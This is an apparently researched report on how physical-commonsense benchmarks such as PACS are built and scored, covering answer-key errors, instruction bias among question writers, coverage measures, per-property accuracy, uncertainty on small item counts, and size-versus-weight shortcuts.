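| Cause of the rejected answer | Questions | Share |
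|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or answer key | 143 | 57.2% |
| Correct answer that the grader failed to recognise | 95 | 38.0% |
| Genuine mistake by the model | 12 | 4.8% |

One faulty answer key contained an arithmetic error. The problem involved the angles between stars, and the answer was a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos *θ*. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be either, but the answer in the key was −√2. The correct answer was 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

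Another error resembles the confusion over "hard". The question was whether an object on a spring could return to its resting position faster with less damping, the resistance that slows its motion. The answer key had "no", which is right if "return" means settling there without overshooting. But an object with less damping can reach the resting position sooner and then swing past it, so the model's answer of "yes" fits the question as written.

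Correcting such problems raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark, from 47.3% to 78.7%. Much of this rise comes from removing 86 of the 202 questions, all of which the model had failed in the review run. If its original correct answers were all on the remaining 116 questions, the removal alone would have raised its score to about 82%. The reliability of the new score therefore depends on whether the reviewers were right to remove those questions.

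Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed about the cause of the rejection on 28.6% of them. A third reviewer decided those cases. The reviewers also saw an AI model's preliminary assessment, which may have influenced them. But genuine model mistakes were such a small share that these disagreements are unlikely to reverse the main finding.

The percentages don't apply to PACS. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only rejected answers on these four benchmarks, so 57.2% is a share of the model's apparent mistakes, not of all questions. Each PACS answer is also a choice between two objects, so a grader can't misread it, and most people know what happens to a dropped vase without deriving anything.

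#### How key errors affect a two-option test

Even a small number of wrong keys matters more as models improve. Suppose a share *e* of the keys in a two-option benchmark are wrong, and a model chooses the truly correct object with probability *a* on every item. Its measured accuracy is then:

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

A model's score counts both correct choices on items with correct keys and wrong choices that happen to match a wrong key. If 5% of keys are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 70% scores 68%, two points too low, while a perfect model scores 95%, five points too low.

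Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 90% on the 200 PACS items that Jiang and colleagues used to test affordances, so 20 of its answers were marked wrong. If 5% of the answer keys were wrong, about half of those 20 answers would actually be correct. The real share of wrong keys is unknown, and a model that shares people's mistaken beliefs would lose fewer points to wrong keys than this estimate implies.

Researchers could estimate the real share of wrong answers in the key by finding items on which several strong models disagree with it, then weighing, scratching or dropping similar objects. They would also need to test a random sample of the other items, because the models and the key can be wrong in the same way.

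## How instructions and example questions decide which properties are covered

A benchmark can have correct answers to all its questions and still leave out much of its subject. If most of the questions are about shape and hardness, a high score is weak evidence that a model knows which objects float, melt or soak up water. In PACS, the 23 question writers chose which properties to ask about, and they all worked from the same instructions.

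### The six example properties

The instructions defined six properties (size, shape, weight, hardness, flexibility and strength), gave example questions for them, and encouraged writers to look at Wikipedia's article on physical properties for more ideas. Yu and colleagues report in a footnote that most of the properties in the finished questions were among these six, and they call this a possible source of bias.

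A chart by Yu and colleagues gives the share of each property:

| Property | Share |
|---|---|
| Shape | 23% |
| Hardness | 18% |
| Size | 15% |
| Flexibility | 12% |
| Strength | 7% |
| Weight | 7% |
| Everything else | 21% |

The printed shares add up to 103%, which is probably too far over 100% to be a rounding error. Depending on where the error is, the six properties make up between 79% and 82% of the total. All other properties, including texture, heat resistance and absorbency, make up the remaining 18% to 21%.

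The chart describes the 1,377 questions, not the 13,400 items. PACS reuses some questions far more often than others, so the shares among items could be quite different. Other researchers could recount the released labels by item and find out what "everything else" contains.

The labels may make the questions look narrower than they are. Writers chose the labels themselves after reading definitions of six properties, and these instructions may have limited which labels they used without limiting what they asked about. For example, someone who wrote about a bottle shattering might have chosen "strength" because it was one of the six, although "brittleness" would have been more accurate.

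### Evidence that question writers copy examples

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in text benchmarks and calls it instruction bias. Question writers pick up patterns from the examples in their instructions, and the finished dataset then contains too many questions with those patterns.

They obtained the original instructions for 14 benchmarks and did the following for each:

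1. Look through the example questions for repeated patterns of two or more words.
2. Merge patterns that mean the same thing or share most of their words, such as "how long did" and "how long was".
3. Take the most frequent one as the dominant pattern.
4. Count how many questions in the finished dataset match it.

On average, 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the collected questions had the dominant pattern. The table shows six of the results. In the patterns, "is" stands for any similar verb, such as "was", "did" or "can".

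| Benchmark | Dominant pattern | Share of examples | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (questions about duration) | How long is | 100% | 87.6% |
| DROP | How many field goals, yards, points or touchdowns | 70% | 62.5% |
| PIQA | How do, how can | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| QUOREF | What is the name | 36.4% | 60% |
| CosmosQA | What is | 87.5% | 38.4% |
| MultiRC | What is | 14.3% | 41.5% |

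The averages give MC-TACO too much weight. Parmar and colleagues count its five parts as separate results, and each part has its own pattern, which appears in 100% of that part's examples. If MC-TACO counts only once, the averages fall to about 65% of examples and 56% of test questions, both still more than half.

A bigger difficulty is that some of the patterns are ordinary English. The dominant pattern in both CosmosQA and MultiRC is "what is", which begins about 40% of the test questions in each. Yet it appears in seven of the eight CosmosQA examples and only one of the seven MultiRC examples. If writers were mainly copying the examples, the two datasets should differ much more, so questions beginning with "what is" are probably just common.

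Parmar and colleagues argue that the tasks themselves probably don't explain the patterns, because people can ask about the same thing in many ways. For example, a question about duration could begin "For how much time" or "What is the duration of". Their argument is more convincing for specific patterns, such as the one about touchdowns, than for general ones such as "what is".

#### A comparison with no examples

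The best evidence that examples cause the repetition comes from a small experiment. Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in language processing to write five questions for each of two tasks, using the original instructions with or without the examples. One task was to ask how long events last, as in MC-TACO. The other was to write questions that require working out which person or thing a passage refers to, as in QUOREF.

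| Task | Dominant pattern with examples | Without examples | Different patterns with examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (duration) | 68% | 38% | 4 | 10 |
| QUOREF | 32% | 8% | 5 | 9 |

The examples made the dominant pattern more common in both tasks, but by different amounts. Even without examples, 38% of the duration questions began with "How long", so people's usual way of asking about time can explain more than half of the phrase's frequency in the version with examples. For QUOREF, the corresponding share is a quarter.

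The percentages are consistent with 50 questions per version, which suggests that all ten students wrote both with and without examples. If some saw the examples first, they may have remembered them when writing without them, so the true effect could be larger than measured. But ten people is a small sample, and graduate students in the field may already have known the datasets.

#### The effect on trained models

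Parmar and colleagues also trained language models on seven of the benchmarks to see whether the patterns affected what the models learned. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the reference answer. They tested T5-base, a small model, on six of the seven. After training only on questions with the dominant pattern, it averaged about 53 on test questions with the pattern and 44 on the others. After training on all the questions, it still averaged about 53 on those with the pattern, but its average on the others rose to about 48.

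For PIQA, the gap shrank from 5.7 points to 0.9, so much of it came from what the training data lacked, not from the other questions being harder. A larger version of T5 had smaller gaps on average, but a larger version of BART, another language model, improved less consistently. Both models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and developers now often test general-purpose models without first training them on the benchmark. For those models, the main concern is which questions the test contains.

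### Whether PACS has the same problem

Parmar and colleagues counted wordings, but the PACS footnote is about properties. Writers could copy a property in new words, or reuse a phrase to ask about many different things. In PIQA, for example, about 43% of the goals begin with "how do" or "how can", yet the subjects range from tacos to clocks, partly because each writer started from a different web page.

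DROP's dominant pattern includes field goals and touchdowns, so it concerns American football as well as phrasing. The task is to do arithmetic with facts from a passage, which could be about anything that involves numbers. But many of DROP's passages may be about football, which would give the writers good reason to ask about touchdowns.

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people copy the content of examples. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) asked students to invent as many creatures or toys as they could in 20 minutes. Some students first spent 90 seconds looking at three examples. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail, and the example toys all involved a ball.

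In the first experiment, 37% of the creatures drawn by students who had seen the examples had tails, compared with 15% for students who hadn't. Balls appeared in 31% of the toys by students who had seen examples and 11% of the toys by those who hadn't. Both groups produced about three ideas per person. In a second experiment, waiting 23 minutes between seeing the examples and drawing did not significantly reduce the copying.

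This makes it plausible that PACS writers copied properties as well as words. But the comparison is imperfect, because the features that Smith and colleagues counted appeared in all three examples, while the PACS examples covered six different properties. All six concern an object's form or how it responds to force, and none concerns heat, light, sound or liquids. If PACS writers behaved like the students, they may have been drawn towards mechanical questions in general, not only towards these six properties.

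#### Other explanations for the narrow range

The six properties may be the ones people think of first, which could explain both why Yu and colleagues chose them and why the writers used them. When psychologists ask people to list the properties of a concept, such as "has four legs" for a dog, the lists leave out much of what people know. *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* notes that some aspects of a concept are difficult to put into words. It is easier to describe an object as big, hard or heavy than to describe how its surface grips a table.

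The videos may also have influenced which properties the writers asked about. Shape, size and flexibility are fairly easy to see when somebody taps or bends a small object, but few people would burn an object or drop it in water while recording its sound. Writers looking at two objects would naturally ask about differences they could see or hear.

All six properties had a definition and an example, but shape is more than three times as common as strength or weight, so something besides the definitions and examples must explain the differences among the six. It could also explain part of the gap between these six and all other properties.

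The instructions probably made the six properties more common, since people copied examples in both sets of experiments. But Yu and colleagues did not collect questions without the examples, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test how the example properties in the PACS instructions affect which properties writers ask about by collecting new questions with three versions of the instructions. One version would keep the original six properties, another would list none, and the third would list six different ones, such as texture, absorbency, transparency, heat resistance, buoyancy and stickiness. Writers who had never worked on PACS would each receive one version at random, and all of them would see the same pairs of objects.

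| Version | Share of the original six if writers mainly copy examples | Share if the six come to mind first |
|---|---|---|
| Original six | High | High |
| No examples | Much lower | About as high |
| A different six | Lowest, with the new six common instead | About as high |

People who didn't know which version of the instructions each writer had received would need to label the questions afterwards, using the same list of properties for every question. If the writers labelled their own questions, a difference between versions might only show that they had borrowed words from the definitions.

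The result would probably fall between the two extremes, so the size of the difference matters. If each version had 20 writers, and the share of the original six typically varied by 15 percentage points between writers, the difference between two versions would have a margin of error of about nine points. That is precise enough to tell whether the share fell from 80% to 40% or only to 75%, but not to tell a fall to 75% from no change.

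Collecting 20 questions from each of 60 writers for the experiment would cost $264 at the $0.22 per question that Yu and colleagues paid, plus the cost of labelling the questions.

Asking people to list every difference they notice between the same pairs of objects would help separate the other two explanations. If they listed mostly differences in shape and hardness when they saw the objects in PACS videos, but not when they saw the same objects on a table, the videos would be part of the reason.

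### Two measures of coverage

Coverage is how many of the properties in a benchmark's stated subject it tests, and how evenly it tests them. To measure coverage, builders first need the share *p*ᵢ of items that test each property *i*. An item that tests two properties can count as half an item for each, so that the shares still add up to 1.

The simpler measure is the combined share of the *k* most common properties. It shows how much of a benchmark depends on a few properties, but not how evenly the items are spread among them.

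The other measure is the effective number of properties, which ecologists also use to describe the diversity of species. It starts from the entropy of the shares:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The effective number of properties is exp(*H*), where *H* is the entropy of the property shares. It is the number of equally common properties that would give the same entropy, so it equals *n* for a benchmark that has *n* properties with equal shares.

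As an invented example, suppose a benchmark covers 16 properties. Six of them share 85% of the items equally, and the other ten share the remaining 15% equally. Each common property has a share of 0.85 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.142, and each rare one has 0.15 ÷ 10 = 0.015. The entropy is:

*H* = −0.85 × ln 0.142 − 0.15 × ln 0.015 ≈ 1.66 + 0.63 = 2.29

The effective number of properties is exp(2.29), or about 9.9, so the benchmark has 16 properties but is only as diverse as one with about ten equally common properties.

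The next table compares it with two other invented benchmarks.

| Shares of the 16 properties | Share of the top six | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 37.5% | 16.0 |
| Six share 85% equally, ten share 15% equally | 85% | 9.9 |
| One has 60%, five have 5% each, ten have 1.5% each | 85% | 5.4 |

The last two have the same top-six share, but one of them is mostly about a single property. Builders should therefore report both measures.

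For PACS, the published chart gives only a range for the effective number of properties. After rescaling the shares to add up to 100%, the effective number is 6.4 if "everything else" is a single property and 10.3 if it consists of ten equally common properties. The released labels would give a more exact figure.

Both measures depend on how the builders divide up the properties. For instance, splitting hardness into resistance to scratching and resistance to pressing would raise the effective number without adding any questions. Two benchmarks are comparable only if they use the same list of properties. The list also has to include properties with no questions, because otherwise neither measure would show that they are missing.

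A benchmark for robots that pack groceries should probably have more items about weight and fragility than about transparency, so a higher effective number isn't always better. When builders want uneven coverage, they should state the share of items they are aiming for on each property and report how far the finished benchmark differs from those shares.

### Remedies during collection

#### Changing the examples

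Leaving out the examples would remove the most obvious source of copying, but writers might then misunderstand the task. PACS writers had to write questions whose answers depended on a property that the question did not name directly, which is difficult to explain without examples.

Examples can also improve people's ideas. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 studies of design tasks. People who saw examples produced fewer categories of ideas and more ideas related to the examples, but their ideas were more novel. The benefits were greater when the examples were few and unusual. Sio and colleagues suggest that an uncommon example may lead people to search one area more deeply. This deeper search could help a benchmark that needs ingenious questions, but a benchmark also needs a wide range of questions, and seeing examples narrowed the range of ideas in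 these studies.

Simply adding more examples may not help much. Parmar and colleagues found five benchmarks where the dominant pattern was more common in at least part of the data than in the instructions. Those five averaged 12 examples, compared with 8.4 across all the tasks in the study.

Asking writers to be original may not work either. In a third experiment, Smith and colleagues told some students to make their creatures as different from the examples as possible. On average, the three example features appeared in 33% of these students' creatures, compared with 25% when students saw the examples without this request and 16% when they saw no examples. The difference between 33% and 25% could be due to chance, but the request showed no sign of reducing copying.

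A more promising remedy is to rotate the examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a growing pool of diverse questions and showing each writer a different random sample, so that writers who may still copy their examples don't all copy the same ones. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites some evidence for this from a 2017 study in which people wrote more varied paraphrases when their examples came from earlier contributions.

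Rotating the example questions works poorly if the pool is narrow. If builders drew six examples at random from a pool with the same mix as PACS, about a quarter of writers would see examples of only the original six properties, and the average writer would see just over one example about any other property. Builders can avoid this by choosing the properties first and then picking an example for each, so that rare properties appear as often as common ones.

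#### Quotas and the three-property rule

PACS had one rule to encourage variety, which required the three trial questions in the qualifying round to cover at least three properties. But a writer could meet it with shape, hardness and size, and Yu and colleagues don't describe a similar rule for the paid questions.

A limit on each property's share would be stronger. If no property could account for more than 10% of the questions, the effective number of properties would be at least ten. Builders could also assign a property to each question in advance, for instance by showing a writer two objects and asking for a question that depends on absorbency.

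Quotas have three main drawbacks:

- **Unnatural questions.** Absorbency hardly matters when comparing a steel spoon with a glass bottle. Writers would need to be able to reject a property that doesn't suit the pair.
- **Missing properties.** A quota covers only the properties on the builders' list. Leaving some questions unrestricted would give writers a chance to think of others.
- **Later changes.** In PACS, reusing questions on new pairs can change which property is relevant, and the unanimity filter may remove more questions about some properties than others. Builders need to check the shares again among the final items.

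Quotas can also require a larger test. To measure a model's accuracy on one property to within about ten percentage points, builders need roughly 96 items. If each item tests one property, measuring 16 properties this precisely would take about 1,540 items, about a third more than the PACS test set contains.

#### Checking coverage as questions arrive

Parmar and colleagues also recommend looking for repeated patterns while a dataset is still growing. In Yu and colleagues' project, the first author reviewed new questions every three days, about 200 in total, and sent feedback to all the writers when he noticed a common pattern. The writers were already naming the relevant properties, so he could have calculated each property's share at every review and asked for fewer questions about shape.

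*LINGO* (Arunkumar, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents a visual tool that can help find repeated wording by comparing the examples in a set of instructions with one another and with the resulting data. In a preliminary survey, three of five specialists mentioned that examples determine how diverse the collected data is. In a later user study, both novices and experts used the tool to write instructions with more varied language and less instruction bias.

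LINGO measures features such as vocabulary and overlapping phrases, so it would not detect that "Which would roll further?" and "Which would fit through a letterbox?" both depend on shape. People, or a model whose labels people have checked, still need to identify the properties each question depends on.

### Questions written by language models

Benchmark builders increasingly use language models to write questions, and these models may narrow the range of properties in the same way. Recent research shows that models can write repetitive questions, but it doesn't directly test how example properties affect the questions they write about objects.

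*Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) found that models writing questions about a passage ask too often about whatever stands out in it. Requesting several diverse questions at once reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it. The study also assigned each question to a particular sentence, which works like a quota. This gives the model less freedom to choose the subject but may make the questions too narrow.

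In *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026), models wrote questions that a structured knowledge base should be able to answer. GPT's questions tended to cluster around a few core topics. In two of the subject areas, questions from different models barely overlapped in meaning. Using several models may therefore widen coverage more than asking one model for more questions.

Training a model to follow instructions may be part of the cause. *BARE* (2025) generated 500 messages with each of two versions of Llama 3.1 70B and counted how many of 20 discussion topics appeared. The version trained to follow instructions covered 14 topics, while the base version, which had learned only to continue text, covered 19. But the base version's output was less diverse in one programming task, where it repeated phrases from the examples in its prompt. This repetition is the closest parallel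 to instruction bias in these studies, although it concerns wording.

Some evidence points against narrowing. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found that most models wrote questions about as diverse as those written by people, though some strong models, including GPT-4.1, wrote less diverse ones. Each model had to list the topics in a text before writing any questions, which may have kept it from asking only about the most obvious topics. A similar step for physical commonsense would be to have a model list every way two objects differ, then write a question about each difference.

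Rotating the examples is also easier with models than with people, because a program can change them for every question. *S³-R1* (2026) selects examples at random for each prompt and discards new questions that are too similar to the originals. According to the paper, changing the examples makes the questions more varied. As with human writers, rotation can't add a property that is missing from the pool of examples.

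The three-version experiment would suit language models well, since each model could write thousands of questions from each set of instructions. Researchers could also change one example at a time. They could replace the question about weight with one about absorbency, for example, and see whether the share of questions about each property changes. The results would apply to benchmarks written by those models, but researchers would need to test human writers separately.

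## What happens to scores when a few properties dominate

About four-fifths of the PACS questions concern six properties, partly because the question writers saw those six as examples. When a benchmark is this concentrated, a model can get a good overall score while knowing little about most of the properties, and there are too few questions about the rare properties to measure its knowledge of them accurately.

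In the invented benchmark with 16 properties, six common properties share 85% of the items equally, and ten rare ones share the other 15%. Suppose a model gets 80% of the items right on each common property and 50%, the score expected from guessing, on each rare one.

### Pooled accuracy and the per-property average

The model's two overall scores are 14 points apart:

- **Pooled accuracy:** 0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 50% = 75.5%
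- **Per-property average:** (6 × 80% + 10 × 50%) ÷ 16 = 61.25%

Pooled accuracy estimates how often the model would be right on new items with the same mix of properties. The per-property average estimates how often it would be right if all 16 properties were equally likely to come up. If the model guesses on every question it can't answer, pooled accuracy corresponds to being able to answer 51% of questions, and the per-property average corresponds to 22.5%.

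The choice of score also affects which improvements look worthwhile. Raising accuracy on the common properties by two points adds 1.7 points to pooled accuracy, while raising it on all ten rare properties by ten points adds 1.5. In the per-property average, the first improvement adds 0.75 points and the second adds 6.25.

An uneven mix of properties can even reverse the ranking of two models. In VEC, the text-only benchmark by Li and colleagues, nearly half of the items on mass, temperature and hardness are about hardness. The table compares BLIP with the larger version of CLIP on these items.

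| Property | Items | BLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 654 | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| Temperature | 422 | 75.0% | 65.9% |
| Hardness | 1,016 | 56.9% | 69.6% |
| Per-property average | | 72.0% | 69.5% |
| Pooled accuracy | 2,092 | 69.0% | 69.9% |

Li and colleagues report the per-property average, which puts BLIP ahead. Weighting each property by its number of items puts CLIP slightly ahead. Both leads are small compared with the effect of changing the prompt, which shifted some of these scores by about six points.

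*An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (Kafle and Kanan, 2017) shows a clearer reversal. Its dataset divides about 1.65 million questions about images into 12 categories. One category, on whether an object is present, has 657,134 questions, while another, on what objects could be used for, has only 521. Across all questions, a simple neural network, MLP, had an accuracy of 81.1%, and a more elaborate model, MCB, had 79.2%. When every category counted equally, MCB scored higher, at 65.8% compared with 60.9% for MLP.

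MCB scored higher than MLP in nine of the 12 categories, but MLP had higher pooled accuracy. Its lead came almost entirely from questions that made no sense for the image, where the right answer was "does not apply". These questions made up 22% of the dataset, and MLP scored 96.0% on them while MCB scored 83.4%. On questions about uses, which hardly affect pooled accuracy, MLP scored 13.5% and MCB 33.9%.

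Kafle and Kanan also calculate a harmonic mean, which divides the number of categories by the sum of 1/accuracy. Low scores reduce it more than they reduce an ordinary average, so it is useful for checking whether a model has serious gaps. By this measure, MCB scored 58.0% and MLP 42.8%.

### How uncertain the scores on rare properties are

Each rare property in the invented benchmark has 1.5% of the items. In a test set the size of PACS's, that is about 17 of 1,164. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* items:

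√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error for an accuracy of 50% on 17 items is √(0.25/17) ≈ 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the model's true accuracy could be from about 26% to 74%.

Having ten rare properties makes misleading results more likely. A model that guesses on all ten has about a 22% chance of getting at least 13 of the 17 items right on one or more of them. That score, 76% or higher, would look like a strength even though the model was only guessing.

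The formula becomes unreliable with so few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it on simulated results whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests gave worse results. If a model gets all 17 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 82% to 100% for a score of 17 out of 17.

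The per-property average is also less precise than pooled accuracy, because ten of the 16 properties have only 17 items each. For the invented model, its margin of error is about 4.7 points, compared with 2.5 for pooled accuracy. Benchmark builders could add a combined score for all the rare properties. With about 175 items, this score would have a margin of around seven points. That is precise enough to show that a model is close to guessing on the rare properties as a group, but not to show which ones it knows.

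### Why shared questions and videos add uncertainty

These margins assume that every item is independent, but PACS items share questions and videos, so each one adds less information than an unrelated item would.

When items come in groups of *m*, statisticians estimate how many independent items would carry the same information:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

*ρ* is the correlation between a model's results on two items in the same group. If *ρ* is 0, the grouping makes no difference. If it is 1, the model gets either all or none of the items in a group right, so each group gives only as much information as a single item.

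*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial equipment maintenance, is an extreme example. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and *ρ* is about 0.9, so its roughly 5,000 questions carry as much information as about 130 independent ones. This increases the margin of error for a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

Each PACS item has two objects, so it belongs to two groups. Each object appears in about 15 test items, so an item shares an object with about 28 others, 14 for each of its objects. If the correlation between two items with one object in common is only 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 28 × 0.05 = 2.4, and the 1,164 items are equivalent to about 485 independent ones. The true correlation may be higher or lower. In two reading tests and a set of translated maths problems, Miller found that allowing for groups made the standard error between 1.1 and 3.1 times as large.

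Reused questions could matter even more for rare properties. In PACS, 119 different questions appear only in the test set. If the test set has few others, each question is used in nearly ten items on average, and a rare property with 17 items may depend on just two questions. A model might then score low on that property because it misunderstood the wording of one of them.

*Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) describes a statistical model for data grouped in two overlapping ways, such as by user and by advertisement. Each result depends on an overall average, a user effect, an advertisement effect, and something specific to that combination. PACS can be modeled the same way, with questions and object pairs as the two groupings. Reusing the same two questions on more pairs then reduces the uncertainty about objects, but not the uncertainty that comes from having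 only two questions.

### When one property predicts another

A property's score may not measure knowledge of that property, even when the benchmark has many questions about it. Larger things are usually heavier, so a model that always chooses the larger object will answer many weight questions correctly without knowing anything about materials.

In *Verb Physics*, Forbes and Choi (2017) wanted to infer from ordinary text how objects compare on five properties: size, weight, strength, rigidness and speed. For example, if somebody threw something, the person was probably larger, heavier and slower than the thing. They also had people compare 3,656 pairs of objects on each property.

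Forbes and Choi note a "significant correlation" between size and weight but don't give a figure for it. Their system could favour the same answer for both properties, but in one test on size this reduced accuracy from 71% to 62%. One property can therefore be an unreliable substitute for another even when the two are correlated. Researchers could use the released comparisons to count how often people judged the larger object to be heavier.

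The same data suggests that filtering for agreement makes some properties more dominant. All three people agreed on 59% of the comparisons for size and 56% for weight, but only 43% for strength and 39% for rigidness. A unanimity rule like the one in PACS would therefore remove more items about strength and rigidness than about size.

#### How well size predicts weight

In *Smaller = Denser, and the Brain Knows It*, Peters, Balzer and Shams (2015) collected the volumes and weights of 195 manufactured objects that people can lift, such as mugs, staplers and shoes. Smaller objects tended to be denser, so weight increased less than proportionally with volume. On average, an object with eight times the volume of another was only about 3.2 times as heavy.

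Their published figures imply a correlation *r* of about 0.7 between volume and weight, with both on logarithmic scales. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the larger of two randomly chosen objects is also the heavier one with probability:

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π ≈ 75%

A model that always judged size correctly but could not judge density would therefore score about 75% on weight questions about such pairs. That score is almost the same as the invented model's pooled accuracy, but it is not evidence that the model can identify which materials are heavy.

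The shortcut of assuming that larger objects are heavier might work even better on PACS, because its annotators couldn't lift the objects either. Peters and colleagues asked ten people to predict the relative weights of unfamiliar objects by sight, and the predictions closely followed the typical relationship between size and weight. If PACS annotators also relied on size, some answers in the key may match the shortcut better than they match the objects' actual weights.

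How strongly size correlates with weight depends on the choice of objects. *From Multi-modal Property Dataset to Robot-centric Conceptual Knowledge About Household Objects* (2019) measured 110 objects in 11 categories, including books, sponges, metal boxes and takeaway cups. Weight had a correlation of 0.19 with length, 0.02 with width and −0.37 with height, so taller objects tended to be lighter. These are single dimensions rather than volumes, but they show that benchmark builders can choose objects for which size is a poor guide to weight. *Learning to Weigh Waste* (2026) reports that the relationship between volume and weight also varies greatly by category across 10,421 measurements of industrial waste.

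#### Pairs that separate size from weight

To test whether a model judges weight by size, benchmark builders need pairs in which the larger object is lighter. For example, a four-litre block of packing foam has about 150 times the volume of a three-centimetre steel cube but weighs about 100 grams, compared with about 210 grams for the cube.

A model could still get this pair right by assuming that steel is always heavier than foam, so the test also needs pairs in which the denser object is lighter.

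| Pair | Heavier object | Always choosing the larger object | Always choosing the denser object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam block (100 g), steel cube (210 g) | Steel cube | Wrong | Right |
| Foam block (100 g), steel spoon (40 g) | Foam block | Right | Wrong |
| Small foam ball (5 g), steel saucepan (1 kg) | Saucepan | Right | Right |

If half the pairs are like the first row and half like the second, either shortcut scores 50%. To do better, a model has to consider both size and density. Pairs like the third row are useful for checking that a model understands the question, but they should have a separate score. Suppose the larger object is heavier in 75% of pairs, and a model gets 95% of those right but only 40% of the others. Its pooled accuracy on weight is about 81%, which doesn't show that it does worse than guessing when size is misleading.

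*Why Far Looks Up* (2026) used this kind of design to study how vision-language models judge distance. In one test, the object farther from the camera was gradually enlarged and the nearer one shrunk, until the farther object was three times as large. Molmo and NVILA became clearly less accurate as the sizes became more misleading. Qwen was near chance throughout, so its results couldn't show whether it relied on size.

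A similar test for weight could keep the steel cube and gradually enlarge the foam block. The foam becomes heavier than the steel at about 8.5 litres. A model that relies on size would choose the foam well before that point, and one that relies only on density would never choose it.

A model that answers such a pair incorrectly could still have the relevant information. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) also found that misleading sizes and positions shifted models' judgments of distance. But even when the models answered incorrectly, the correct order could be read from their internal representations of the objects. Likewise, a model might represent that a cube is steel and still choose the larger object.

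Text-only models can make similar mistakes. In *Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context*, Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa (2023) asked language models to compare the sizes of objects in situations that sometimes reversed the usual order. The larger models could use words such as "in" and "into" to tell which object was bigger, but when the clue was in the verb, they relied on the objects' usual sizes.

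### What PACS shows by property

Yu and colleagues chart AudioCLIP's accuracy on questions containing each of the most common words in the benchmark. AudioCLIP was less accurate on questions with words related to heat, such as "hot" and "fire", than it was overall (60.0%).

A likely reason is that the videos don't show people heating the objects, so a model must have already learned what heat does to each material. But the chart groups questions by the words they contain, not by the properties they test. A question that mentions fire could be about melting, burning or how quickly a handle gets hot, so the result doesn't show which of these caused AudioCLIP's errors.

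The other chart compares versions of Merlot Reserve trained with and without sound. Sound didn't lower any property's score by much, and it helped most on questions about texture and flexibility. This makes sense because a fingernail sounds different on a rough surface than on a smooth one, and thin, flexible sheets often crackle when bent.

However, the evidence for these particular gains is weak. Sound raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points for the large version of the model and about 2.5 for the small one. If flexibility makes up 12% of test items, as it does of questions, its score comes from about 140 items. At 70% accuracy, each version's flexibility score has a standard error of about four points.

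Both versions answered the same items, so it is best to compare their results item by item, as Miller recommends. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the difference between their scores also has a standard error of about four points, so a gain on flexibility would need to be about eight points to be distinguishable from chance. Texture is not one of the six common properties and probably has fewer items. If it has 35, a gain on texture would need to be about 15 points.

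Two other problems make the chart harder to interpret. The largest of several uncertain gains is probably an overestimate, because chance helps determine which gain is largest. The property labels also may not fit questions reused on new pairs. Yu and colleagues averaged the overall scores over five training runs, but every run used the same test items, so averaging reduces only the variation between runs.

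The charts are therefore more useful for suggesting what to test next than for ranking a model's abilities. To check the result for texture, researchers could write roughly 100 new questions that depend on texture, each about a different pair of objects, and test the same models with and without sound.

### When uneven weights are justified

Having more items on some properties can make a benchmark more representative. If shape and size matter more often than transparency in daily life, a benchmark with equal numbers of items on all 16 properties gives a worse estimate of how often a model is right in ordinary use. Kafle and Kanan similarly argue that balancing every category of question about images would distort the "natural statistics of the real-world", and they recommend averaging scores by category instead of changing the mix of questions.

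Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the per-property average depends on how the builders divide up the list. If they merged the ten rare properties into one category called "everything else", as the published PACS chart does, the same answers would raise the invented model's average from 61.25% to (6 × 80% + 50%) ÷ 7 ≈ 75.7%.

Pooled accuracy reflects real use only if the mix of questions matches how often each property comes up in practice. In PACS, the mix depends on what the question writers thought to ask. Nobody measured how often a robot or a person needs to judge shape, for example.

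Builders who want a score for a particular use can choose the weights openly. For the invented model, any such score has the form:

*w* × 80% + (1 − *w*) × 50%

Here *w* is the total weight of the six common properties, which is 0.85 in pooled accuracy and 0.375 in the per-property average. If a developer recorded a kitchen robot's decisions and found that 95% of them depended on the common properties, the score for that use would be 78.5%. If only half did, the score would be 65%.

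The weights should also reflect how serious mistakes are. Suppose heat resistance matters in 1.5% of a robot's decisions, but a mistake about it does 20 times as much damage as an average mistake about anything else. Its share of the weight should then be (0.015 × 20) ÷ (0.015 × 20 + 0.985) ≈ 23%, about the same as shape's share in PACS. A property with that much weight needs far more than 17 items.

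No single set of weights suits every reader, so benchmark builders should publish the number of items and the accuracy for each property. Readers can then calculate a score with weights that suit their purpose and see how much of it depends on properties with few items.

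## Testing whether questions can be answered without seeing or hearing the objects

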